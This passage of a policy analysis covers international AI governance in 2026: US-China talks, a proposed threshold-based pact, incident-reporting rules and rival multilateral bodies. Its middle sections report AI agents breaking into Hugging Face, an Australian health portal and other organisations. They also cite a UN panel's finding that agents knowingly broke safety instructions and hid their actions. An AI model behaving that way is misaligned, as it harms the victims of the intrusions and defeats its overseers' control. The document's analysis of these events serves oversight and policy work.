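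Tegmark doubts that the two countries need to trust each other to avoid this. He expects each government to restrain its own companies once it understands that they might build something it cannot control, just as it already sets safety standards for medicines. Both countries could keep developing AI tools for particular tasks, and they would then share an interest in stopping others from building uncontrollable systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, using the race model from KU Leuven and Tegmark's institute.

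Amodei agrees that control could fail but thinks researchers can solve the problem if they have enough time, so he wants both a lead and a slower pace. He and Tegmark therefore disagree largely about how likely failure is. Tegmark is right that there is nothing to win if losing control is nearly certain, but a government that greatly fears its rival may still go ahead if the chance is 10 per cent, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. Tegmark's plan also depends on what political leaders believe, and President Trump has called fear of AI a hoax.

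### American and Chinese talks since 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment included no means of checking compliance, but it also required little of either country, since neither had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

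The next agreement came almost two years later. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, called "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then visited the White House, where he and Trump agreed to create a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what the countries would tell each other.

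CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the following Monday, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Guo called the talks an "important pathway" and said they rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. This position lets China deal with the United States as an equal while appealing to middle powers, which complain about arrangements that involve only the two largest powers.

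On 29 September, days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. He had already said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Critics of the leverage argument would expect this from a leading country that sees little to gain by bargaining. But Trump also doubts that AI is very dangerous, so he might have refused even if the United States had no lead.

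Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had promised the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. This agreement covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is less firmly established. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

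Chinese accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi asked for cooperation to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could mean much more or much less than Bessent's version. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, stresses managing differences and a planned joint action plan on "strategic stability". As of late November, neither government was known to have published results from a separate session of the AI dialogue, or any exchange of testing methods.

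The limit on military AI could still matter later. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He said commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments had clearly defined which decisions humans must make. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent describes it, does not specify which decisions those are.

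### Whether the lead caused any of this

The record does not fit well with a simple version of the leverage argument, in which China concedes more when it is further behind. Epoch AI's index put China 14 months behind in May 2024, but the Geneva talks that month produced nothing. By September 2026, most estimates put the lag at six to eight months, and the two governments agreed on a good deal more.

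However, this comparison is weak evidence against leverage. Epoch's figure came from later analysis that the negotiators did not have, and it was high because a Chinese model had only just surpassed GPT-4, an advance that may have made Chinese officials more confident. There are also only a few meetings to compare.

Other changes between 2024 and 2026 could also help explain the talks. The United States had a new president who was also negotiating about trade, and the September summit produced recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China had leverage too, because the American side worried about shortages of Chinese rare earths and other minerals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and VOA reports that Australia later accused another OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Bessent listed uncontrollable autonomous agents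 among the subjects for future talks. Fear of such accidents could have led both governments to talk even if neither had been ahead.

The events of November are slightly better evidence about provocation. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Xi still met Trump three days later, and the two reached an understanding about military AI. So new controls do not always end talks, at least when little is being asked of either side. This does not show that the controls helped, since Xi was hosting an international summit in Shenzhen that week and had many reasons to meet Trump.

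McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on, given their relationship. Neither government has yet asked the other to limit its frontier AI, so the record provides almost no evidence of whether a lead would win better terms in a serious negotiation. Accounts of what Chinese officials offered and demanded in private would be better evidence. It would also help to see whether China becomes more or less willing to discuss testing if the new chip limits widen the gap.

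### Wagman's pact without trust

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, opposes an agreement with China, arguing that nobody could verify China's compliance. He has a professional interest in lighter rules for the industry, but many supporters of an agreement share his concern. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that perfect verification is impossible, but still proposes a pact.

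She does not expect Washington and Beijing to agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI. She thinks they could agree about catastrophes that would hurt them both, such as AI systems that copy themselves, escape supervision or help someone make a biological weapon. They would not negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. They would decide in advance which warning signs should make them brake, and which kinds of development would then slow down or stop. The signs might include:

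- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests
- a sudden advance towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- an unusual increase in a developer's use of compute
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The brakes would apply before a model reached the dangerous capability, since afterwards might be too late. Wagman wants cheating on the pact to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each country would rather comply. For instance, if a country could gain 10 by cheating but would lose 40 if caught, a one-in-four chance of getting caught would cancel the gain. Neither government would have to trust the other's intentions.

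Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering to which both the United States and China belong. Its members inspect one another's laws and publish the names of countries with weak controls, which makes banks more cautious about doing business there. That pressure works on many smaller countries. It is harder to see who could impose a painful penalty on the United States or China, except each other. The gain from cheating would also be much larger if the winner could dominate the world, so a one-in-four chance of detection would be too low to deter it.

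The two governments would also need to measure the warning signs. Amodei's outside evaluators could do this inside American companies, but Wagman points out that they would not tell Beijing whether another American laboratory was continuing in secret, or tell Washington what Chinese companies were doing. AI systems are already helping to build their successors, so companies might pass a threshold before negotiators agree on it.

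Under a pact of this kind, the country that is ahead would normally reach a warning sign first and have to slow down, while the other could continue until it reached the same point. China would therefore not have to accept being permanently behind, which removes one of its main reasons to refuse. For the same reason, an American government that wants to keep its lead would find the pact harder to sign.

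## What an international reporting body would do

Under Wagman's pact, the United States and China would have to slow down when certain warning signs appeared. A reporting body would only require them to tell others what had gone wrong. Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, first into the Australian health portal and then into Hugging Face, gave governments a reason to want such a body.

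No such body exists. Anyone designing one would have to decide what counts as an incident, who reports it, how soon and to whom, what the report contains, who may read it, and what happens after it is filed.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement with three requests. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and improve transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems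 cross agreed thresholds.

The second request covers reporting and the third covers the new institution, so governments could begin sharing reports before a new body exists. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

On launch day, the official list had 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some news reports gave 21 or 22 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

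This group is neither a coalition of democracies nor a universal body. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the call because the risks cross borders, and that its supporters must keep looking for ways to involve more countries. Most of the signatories are middle powers, which have an interest in learning about accidents at foreign companies and would have few of their own to report.

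The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The absence of the United States and China matters most, because most of the reports would probably concern their companies. Even in the network of AI safety institutes, only five of the ten members had signed.

### The Security Council meeting

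France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI two days later. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four guests briefed the governments, and all of them wanted more information about incidents.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted "accurate and speedy" reports, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another. Amodei proposed a narrower system for incidents "significant to global security," as paraphrased in Xinhua's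 *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the detailed records of what an AI agent did. His company had been the victim in July, and it runs a platform for open-source AI, so it gains when companies share more. Altman and Amodei both had incidents to explain, and a common system would require their competitors to disclose theirs too.

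The governments gave different answers:

- **United States.** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a global regulator. He wanted international work to focus on sharing best practices, and he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. American companies lead the field, so a global regulator would mostly regulate them.
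- **China.** Ambassador Fu Cong asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also attacked technology cliques, an apparent reference to the American-led groups that shut China out. Beijing wants those groups to fail, and none of the published accounts of his speech mentions an offer to report incidents at Chinese companies.
- **Britain.** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Britain therefore has a reason to save any agreement for its own summit.
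- **France.** Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. As the meeting's host and the home of the developer Mistral, France would like a large part in drafting them.

Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said any dialogue should be between governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. If other states agreed with Russia, companies could not report directly to an international body.

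The UN summit ended without an agreement on AI, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports. The main initiative since then has been French President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed on 10 November. They promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the document lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

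### Reporting schemes that already exist

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has done the most to make incident reports comparable. In 2025 it published a common framework listing 29 kinds of information that a report could contain. No company has to use the framework, but anyone who does must include seven of the 29. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage, so it can find only those already made public.

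The European Union and a few American states have binding reporting rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A 2025 code of practice sets exact deadlines, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

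California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, because in 2025 it thought companies should disclose more before governments wrote stricter rules. Amodei now thinks disclosure is not enough. Anthropic already had staff and procedures for reporting, so these duties cost it less than they would a new competitor.

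| Scheme | Deadline for a first report | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework and monitor | None | China, India and other non-members; companies inside may ignore it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Developers that do not offer models in the EU |
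| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Foreign governments, which have no right to see the reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Foreign governments, as in California |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None; members exchange methods of measurement | China and every other non-member |

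Since November 2025, China has also required companies that run computer networks there to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Those reports stay with the Chinese government, much as California's stay with American officials. A developer could comply with every law in the table without telling victims in other countries about an incident.

### What counts as an incident

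Many legal definitions depend on harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither of the summer's intrusions appears to have injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met those conditions.

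If the reporting threshold is vague, companies can persuade themselves that an event falls below it. If it is too low, officials receive thousands of reports about chatbots giving bad advice and may miss a serious one. An international body could avoid some of these problems by listing events that must be reported regardless of the harm they cause. The list might include any case where an AI system enters someone else's computer without permission. Both intrusions would clearly qualify, and an engineer could recognise such an event without waiting for a legal opinion.

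A list like that works less well for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer discovers during testing that a model can help design a biological weapon. Nobody has been attacked, so the duty to report would have to depend on a test score, and governments would first have to agree on the test. The Call for Control mentions capability thresholds but leaves that agreement for later.

### Who reports, and when the time starts

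The developer usually knows most about an incident and has the most to lose by admitting it. A simple calculation shows how fear of blame can defeat a reporting duty. Suppose that reporting costs a company c in lost business and lawsuits. If it stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then pays c plus a penalty F for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper when

c < q(c + F), which simplifies to F > c(1 − q)/q.

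If half of all hidden incidents become known, the penalty for hiding one must be larger than the cost of reporting it. If only one in ten becomes known, the penalty must be more than nine times that cost. Few legislatures would set a fine that high for a near miss, and no international body could collect one from the United States or China.

The alternative is to make reporting less risky. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to the space agency NASA. The aviation regulator usually does not punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI body could accept confidential reports of near misses while still requiring named reports of intrusions. If it kept every report confidential, companies could use reporting to avoid responsibility for real damage.

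Victims can report too, which makes silence riskier for the developer. But they may not notice an intrusion, or may not realise that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably behind it. Employees can also report, if the law protects them from dismissal.

A deadline also needs a starting point. The 72 hours could run from the event, from when someone discovers it, or from when the company formally determines that it was an incident. New York uses the last option, which is fair to companies that need time to investigate but also gives those that want to delay reporting a reason to prolong the investigation.

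### Where a report goes

A company could report to its own government, which would then decide whether to inform the international body. Most states would probably prefer this, since it resembles how governments already report nuclear accidents. But it also lets a government withhold a report by calling it a matter of national security, and each additional office adds delay. If the company, its government and the international body could each take 72 hours, a foreign victim might wait nine days for a warning.

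Direct reporting by companies would be faster, but the American government might refuse to let its companies tell an international office about weaknesses that its own officials had not yet seen. A compromise would be to send the report to both at once and give the government a short time to object to particular details.

In the first few days, a victim mainly needs to know that an AI system got in, which computer it reached and whether it is still active. The full explanation can come later. The European code works this way, with an initial report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Delangue's full traces would be most useful at the last stage, when researchers are trying to prevent a similar attack, but attackers could also use them as instructions.

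Different readers should get different versions of a report. The affected government might get everything relevant to its own systems, technical experts a version without secrets, and the public a summary. SB 53 takes a cautious approach, exempting reports from public-records requests and having the state publish an anonymised summary once a year. But a yearly summary comes too late to serve as a warning, and if an international body published only that, states that could not read the originals would have little reason to trust it.

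### What happens after a report

At the least, the body would store the report and look for patterns. It could also warn likely victims, send investigators, or bring governments together to decide on a response. None of these steps would stop a company from carrying on as before.

Critics consider this a fatal weakness. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls for coordination but wanted much stronger measures. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he asks every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, stop the most dangerous research, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements.

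Reporting is compatible with these policies, and regulators would need incident reports to enforce them. But Aguirre's demands help explain the American government's suspicion. If every report leads to a demand for licences or a halt to research, an official who opposes both has a reason to oppose the reports.

### Two intrusions under a 72-hour duty

Suppose that in June 2026 developers and victims everywhere had been required to report within 72 hours, and that the body had passed on warnings as soon as it received them.

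The agent broke into the Australian portal, which holds statistics on the Medicare health system, on 18 June. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. The Australian government learned of the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting.

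The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. It told the public on 21 July.

| Report | What happened | 72 hours from the event | 72 hours from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | Public statement on 16 July | 14 July, two days sooner | Little or no gain |
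| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | Public statement on 21 July | 14 July, seven days sooner, but before OpenAI knew | 23 July, no gain |
| OpenAI, on the Medicare portal | Government informed on 10 September | 21 June, 81 days sooner, but only if OpenAI knew | Depends on when OpenAI found out |

The reporting duty would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI reported what its agents had done about a day after finding out. The longest delay was the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it, and a deadline cannot make a company report something it has not noticed. An international body might have shortened that week by asking every frontier developer to check its records as soon as Hugging Face reported the attack. But Hugging Face had announced the attack publicly, so developers could have checked without being asked.

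In the Medicare case, how much sooner Australia would have been told depends on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. If OpenAI had noticed it immediately, Australia would have known by 21 June. Even if the report had passed through three offices that each took the full 72 hours, it would have arrived on 27 June, 75 days sooner than it did. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, the deadline would have been 4 August, 37 days sooner. If it found out only a day or two before telling Australia, the duty would have made no difference.

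An early report could also have helped others. A warning on 21 June would have reached governments and companies 20 days before the Hugging Face attack began. Nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would have had to explain an agent's intrusion to outsiders before it ran the test in July.

Similarly, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Part of that delay may also have come before anyone noticed the breaches. A 72-hour rule would therefore also need to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and check them regularly. Otherwise, companies that checked their systems less carefully would find and report fewer incidents.

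Australia told the public 13 days after it learned of the intrusion, a separate delay that a confidential system would not have changed. A government may need time to secure its systems before it announces an intrusion, though it may also want to put off an embarrassing announcement.

### Whether rivals would share reports

Supporters often treat reporting as the easiest place for rivals to start, because a government can send a warning without limiting its own AI development. Events in September partly support this view. Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council, but in the same week the United States and China agreed to set up their own incident channel.

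Reporting an incident can give away an advantage even if it places no limits on AI development. If an American company reported that its agents had escaped a secure environment, Chinese developers would learn roughly how capable those agents were, which might help them build similar ones. In the Hugging Face case this loss was small, since OpenAI published a detailed report anyway. It would be much larger for a near miss that no one outside the laboratory knew about.

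Reports also reveal the victim's weaknesses. Australia would not want every government to know how to break into a health portal before the site was repaired. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires technology companies to report newly discovered software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the state might be stockpiling those flaws for attacks. The American government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. Each government would have reason to fear what the other might do with a shared database.

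The exchange would be uneven, too. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. Chinese companies may have had fewer such incidents or said less about them. Either way, the United States could expect to give more information than it received, at least at first. China could answer that the companies taking the greatest risks should have the most to report.

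Neither side could easily tell whether the other had nothing to report or was hiding an incident. Reporting avoids this problem only when the harm reaches someone outside the developer's control. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a Canadian hospital, Canada could report the attack even if China did not. If the same agent escaped inside a Chinese laboratory and engineers shut it down an hour later, other countries would have to rely on China to tell them.

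Rivals could share warnings to foreign victims more easily than other kinds of reports, because the warnings need contain few technical secrets, the victim can often confirm them, and every state might need one. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions. A group open to all states suits this task because an agent can attack a computer in any country.

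Reports about near misses and newly discovered capabilities are more sensitive, and outsiders can rarely check them. Governments that already share intelligence would find it easier to exchange these reports, though even allies cannot assume they will get access. In June, an American order cut allies off from Anthropic's models. If only friendly states took part, however, they would hear nothing about dangerous discoveries in China, which are among those they would most want to know about.

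## The case for including every state from the start

Supporters of the inclusive-first view want every state, including China, inside a reporting body. Ryan makes their case in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a direct reply to Amodei published in June 2026. He argues that AI can harm people in any country, so the rules need to reach every country. He also argues that governments will not cooperate well with rules they had no part in writing.

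Ryan praises Amodei for accepting that disclosure by companies is not enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. He objects to the international part of the plan. Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan points out that the nuclear age produced treaties and inspectors for rivals as well as alliances of friends. He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
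- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Negotiators would draw on decades of arms control to design verification that works between rivals.
- A body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The UN would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

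The General Assembly could open talks and give exposed states a large part in them even if the United States objected. Restricting a dangerous system would be much harder, because the body would need help from the government of the country where the developer works. Ryan does not explain how it would get that help.

### How far the rules must reach

A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances. The UN's scientific panel found that a local failure of an AI agent could likewise spread across national borders, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

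However, AI can harm a country that can do little to prevent it. If the American and Chinese governments made their own companies safe, people in Peru would benefit even if Peru had no seat on any international body. Ryan says verifiers need to see "where the risks actually sit", and most of those risks are currently in the United States and China. His argument about reach is therefore a strong reason to include China but a weaker one to include all 193 UN members.

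The case for wide membership gets stronger as capable models spread. A criminal group could run a downloaded Chinese model in a country that has no AI developers, and only that country's police could arrest them. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits where this could happen, but the number of possible places will probably grow as hardware improves.

### Three sources of legitimacy

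The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from their results. Supporters of a coalition of democracies often use "legitimacy" in another sense, to mean that the member governments answer to their own voters.

| Source of legitimacy | A body of all states | A body of democracies |
|---|---|---|
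| Participation | Strong, since every government has a seat | Weak, since most of the world must accept rules it did not write |
| Democratic members | Weak, since many member governments do not answer to voters | Strong, if the members really are democracies |
| Results | Uncertain: it covers more places but may agree on less | Uncertain: it may agree on more but cannot see inside China |

Including every government would not give every person a voice, because people living under a dictatorship have little influence over what their ambassador says. A coalition of democracies has a different problem, because voters in Zambia cannot remove the officials in Washington or London who write rules that Zambia is expected to follow. Amodei's plan does not rule out inviting poorer democracies to help draft the standards, which could reduce this problem. But Ryan notes that Amodei mentions developing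 countries only once in his essay, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to share.

Participation matters most when the coalition has little to threaten or offer. A country that wants American chips may accept American conditions even if it considers them unfair. But access to chips cannot ensure that its hospitals report attacks promptly or that its police look for people misusing a downloaded model. The country's officials need to believe that the rules serve them too for that work to be done.

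Wide participation can also make the rules better. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) describes the panel's findings about Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Testers working only in English would not discover this. A coalition could hire Tigrinya speakers without giving Eritrea a vote, but it would first have to know the problem existed.

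### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, over strong US objections. The members come from 37 countries. In their first report, on 1 July, they included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They warned that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced models themselves. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

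In its first thematic brief, released on 21 September, the panel analysed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

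The brief appeared two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, which is fast for a UN body. But OpenAI had already published its own account. The brief is therefore good evidence that the panel can assess an accident quickly, but it doesn't show that the panel could learn about one that a company or government wanted to hide.

Some critics doubt that the UN's scientific panel can stay out of politics. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already a political choice. He also thinks the UN's plan to spread AI quickly would make poorer countries more dependent on the large companies whose power worries the panel.

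The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, researchers and civil society. (Their employer, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.) The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of preparation. Governments were the only group whose top-ranked priority was capacity-building, meaning help with acquiring skills, computers and other resources. Most other groups ranked safety first.

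That difference matters to anyone who hopes a universal body will concentrate on dangerous models, because governments would run it and many of them have other priorities. Tanner and colleagues also report that several participants at a private meeting later in July thought the Geneva meeting had given governments in the Global South, roughly the world's developing countries, their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that. Camelli and de Mooij say it also received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

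### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, is open to all states but still far from including them all. The 29 countries that signed its founding agreement in July included 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa. Supercar Blondie is an unlikely source, but its regional totals match those in the MIT Sloan article.

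Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that WAICO had 38 signatories by mid-August. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight of the nine newcomers: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. At least 13 of the 38 signatories are African, although participants at the Brookings meeting had said WAICO had few African members. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined.

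The organisation gives each member one vote in its governing council, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a Kommersant column by Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The governing council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories became members and voted, 26 votes could pass a decision, so China alone could not block one.

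Sytnik points out that members with equal votes can still have unequal influence. WAICO's permanent staff will work in Shanghai and will probably prepare many of the council's decisions. The agreement does not limit how much of the budget one donor can provide, and creates no permanent body of independent scientists. Members must settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Like the UN Dialogue, WAICO deals only with civilian AI.

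WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these functions requires a member to test a frontier model or report an accident. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, still thinks WAICO deserves attention because it might eventually produce binding rules, which he says the UN's current initiatives cannot do.

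WAICO is still being set up. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so, its foreign ministry said, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the state broadcaster Vesti reported.

### Whether a closed coalition helps Beijing

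Critics of the coalition worry that excluded countries will turn to China. CEIAS, a European research institute that studies Asia, thinks the sudden American restrictions on Anthropic's models could make China look like the more predictable partner. It also expects WAICO to give Beijing a permanent group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

Some evidence suggests that customers reacted to the restrictions. The newsletter *Tug-of-War* (2026) reports that the American startup Lindy moved all its work to DeepSeek's models during the 18-day ban. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to different models, Chinese models' share of use by American firms rose from about 11 per cent before February to more than 30 per cent. But Chinese models were also 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than the best American ones, so price may explain much of the change. A company's choice of software is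 also weak evidence of which international organisation its government will join.

The timing counts against a simple version of the critics' argument. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so that group cannot have prompted the proposal. China also founded WAICO while taking part in the UN's work on AI. Even if democracies gave China a full role in a universal body, China might still want an organisation in Shanghai where it has more influence.

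Countries may also join for the technology rather than out of resentment. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's plans for governing AI would attract little support without its impressive models. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and new centres for applying AI, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). A coalition of democracies could compete by making better offers, even if it kept its membership small.

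The American coalition would have more difficulty if it forced countries to choose between it and the Chinese group. In August, Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both. Sytnik says countries that joined the Chinese group could lose their place in the American one, though this was not a formal rule. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, was considering an invitation to join WAICO. An ultimatum might keep Singapore out of WAICO, but it could also push Kazakhstan, which borders China, out of the American group. Starting small therefore seems less of a risk to the coalition than demanding that its partners stay out of other groups.

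### What middle powers and developing countries want

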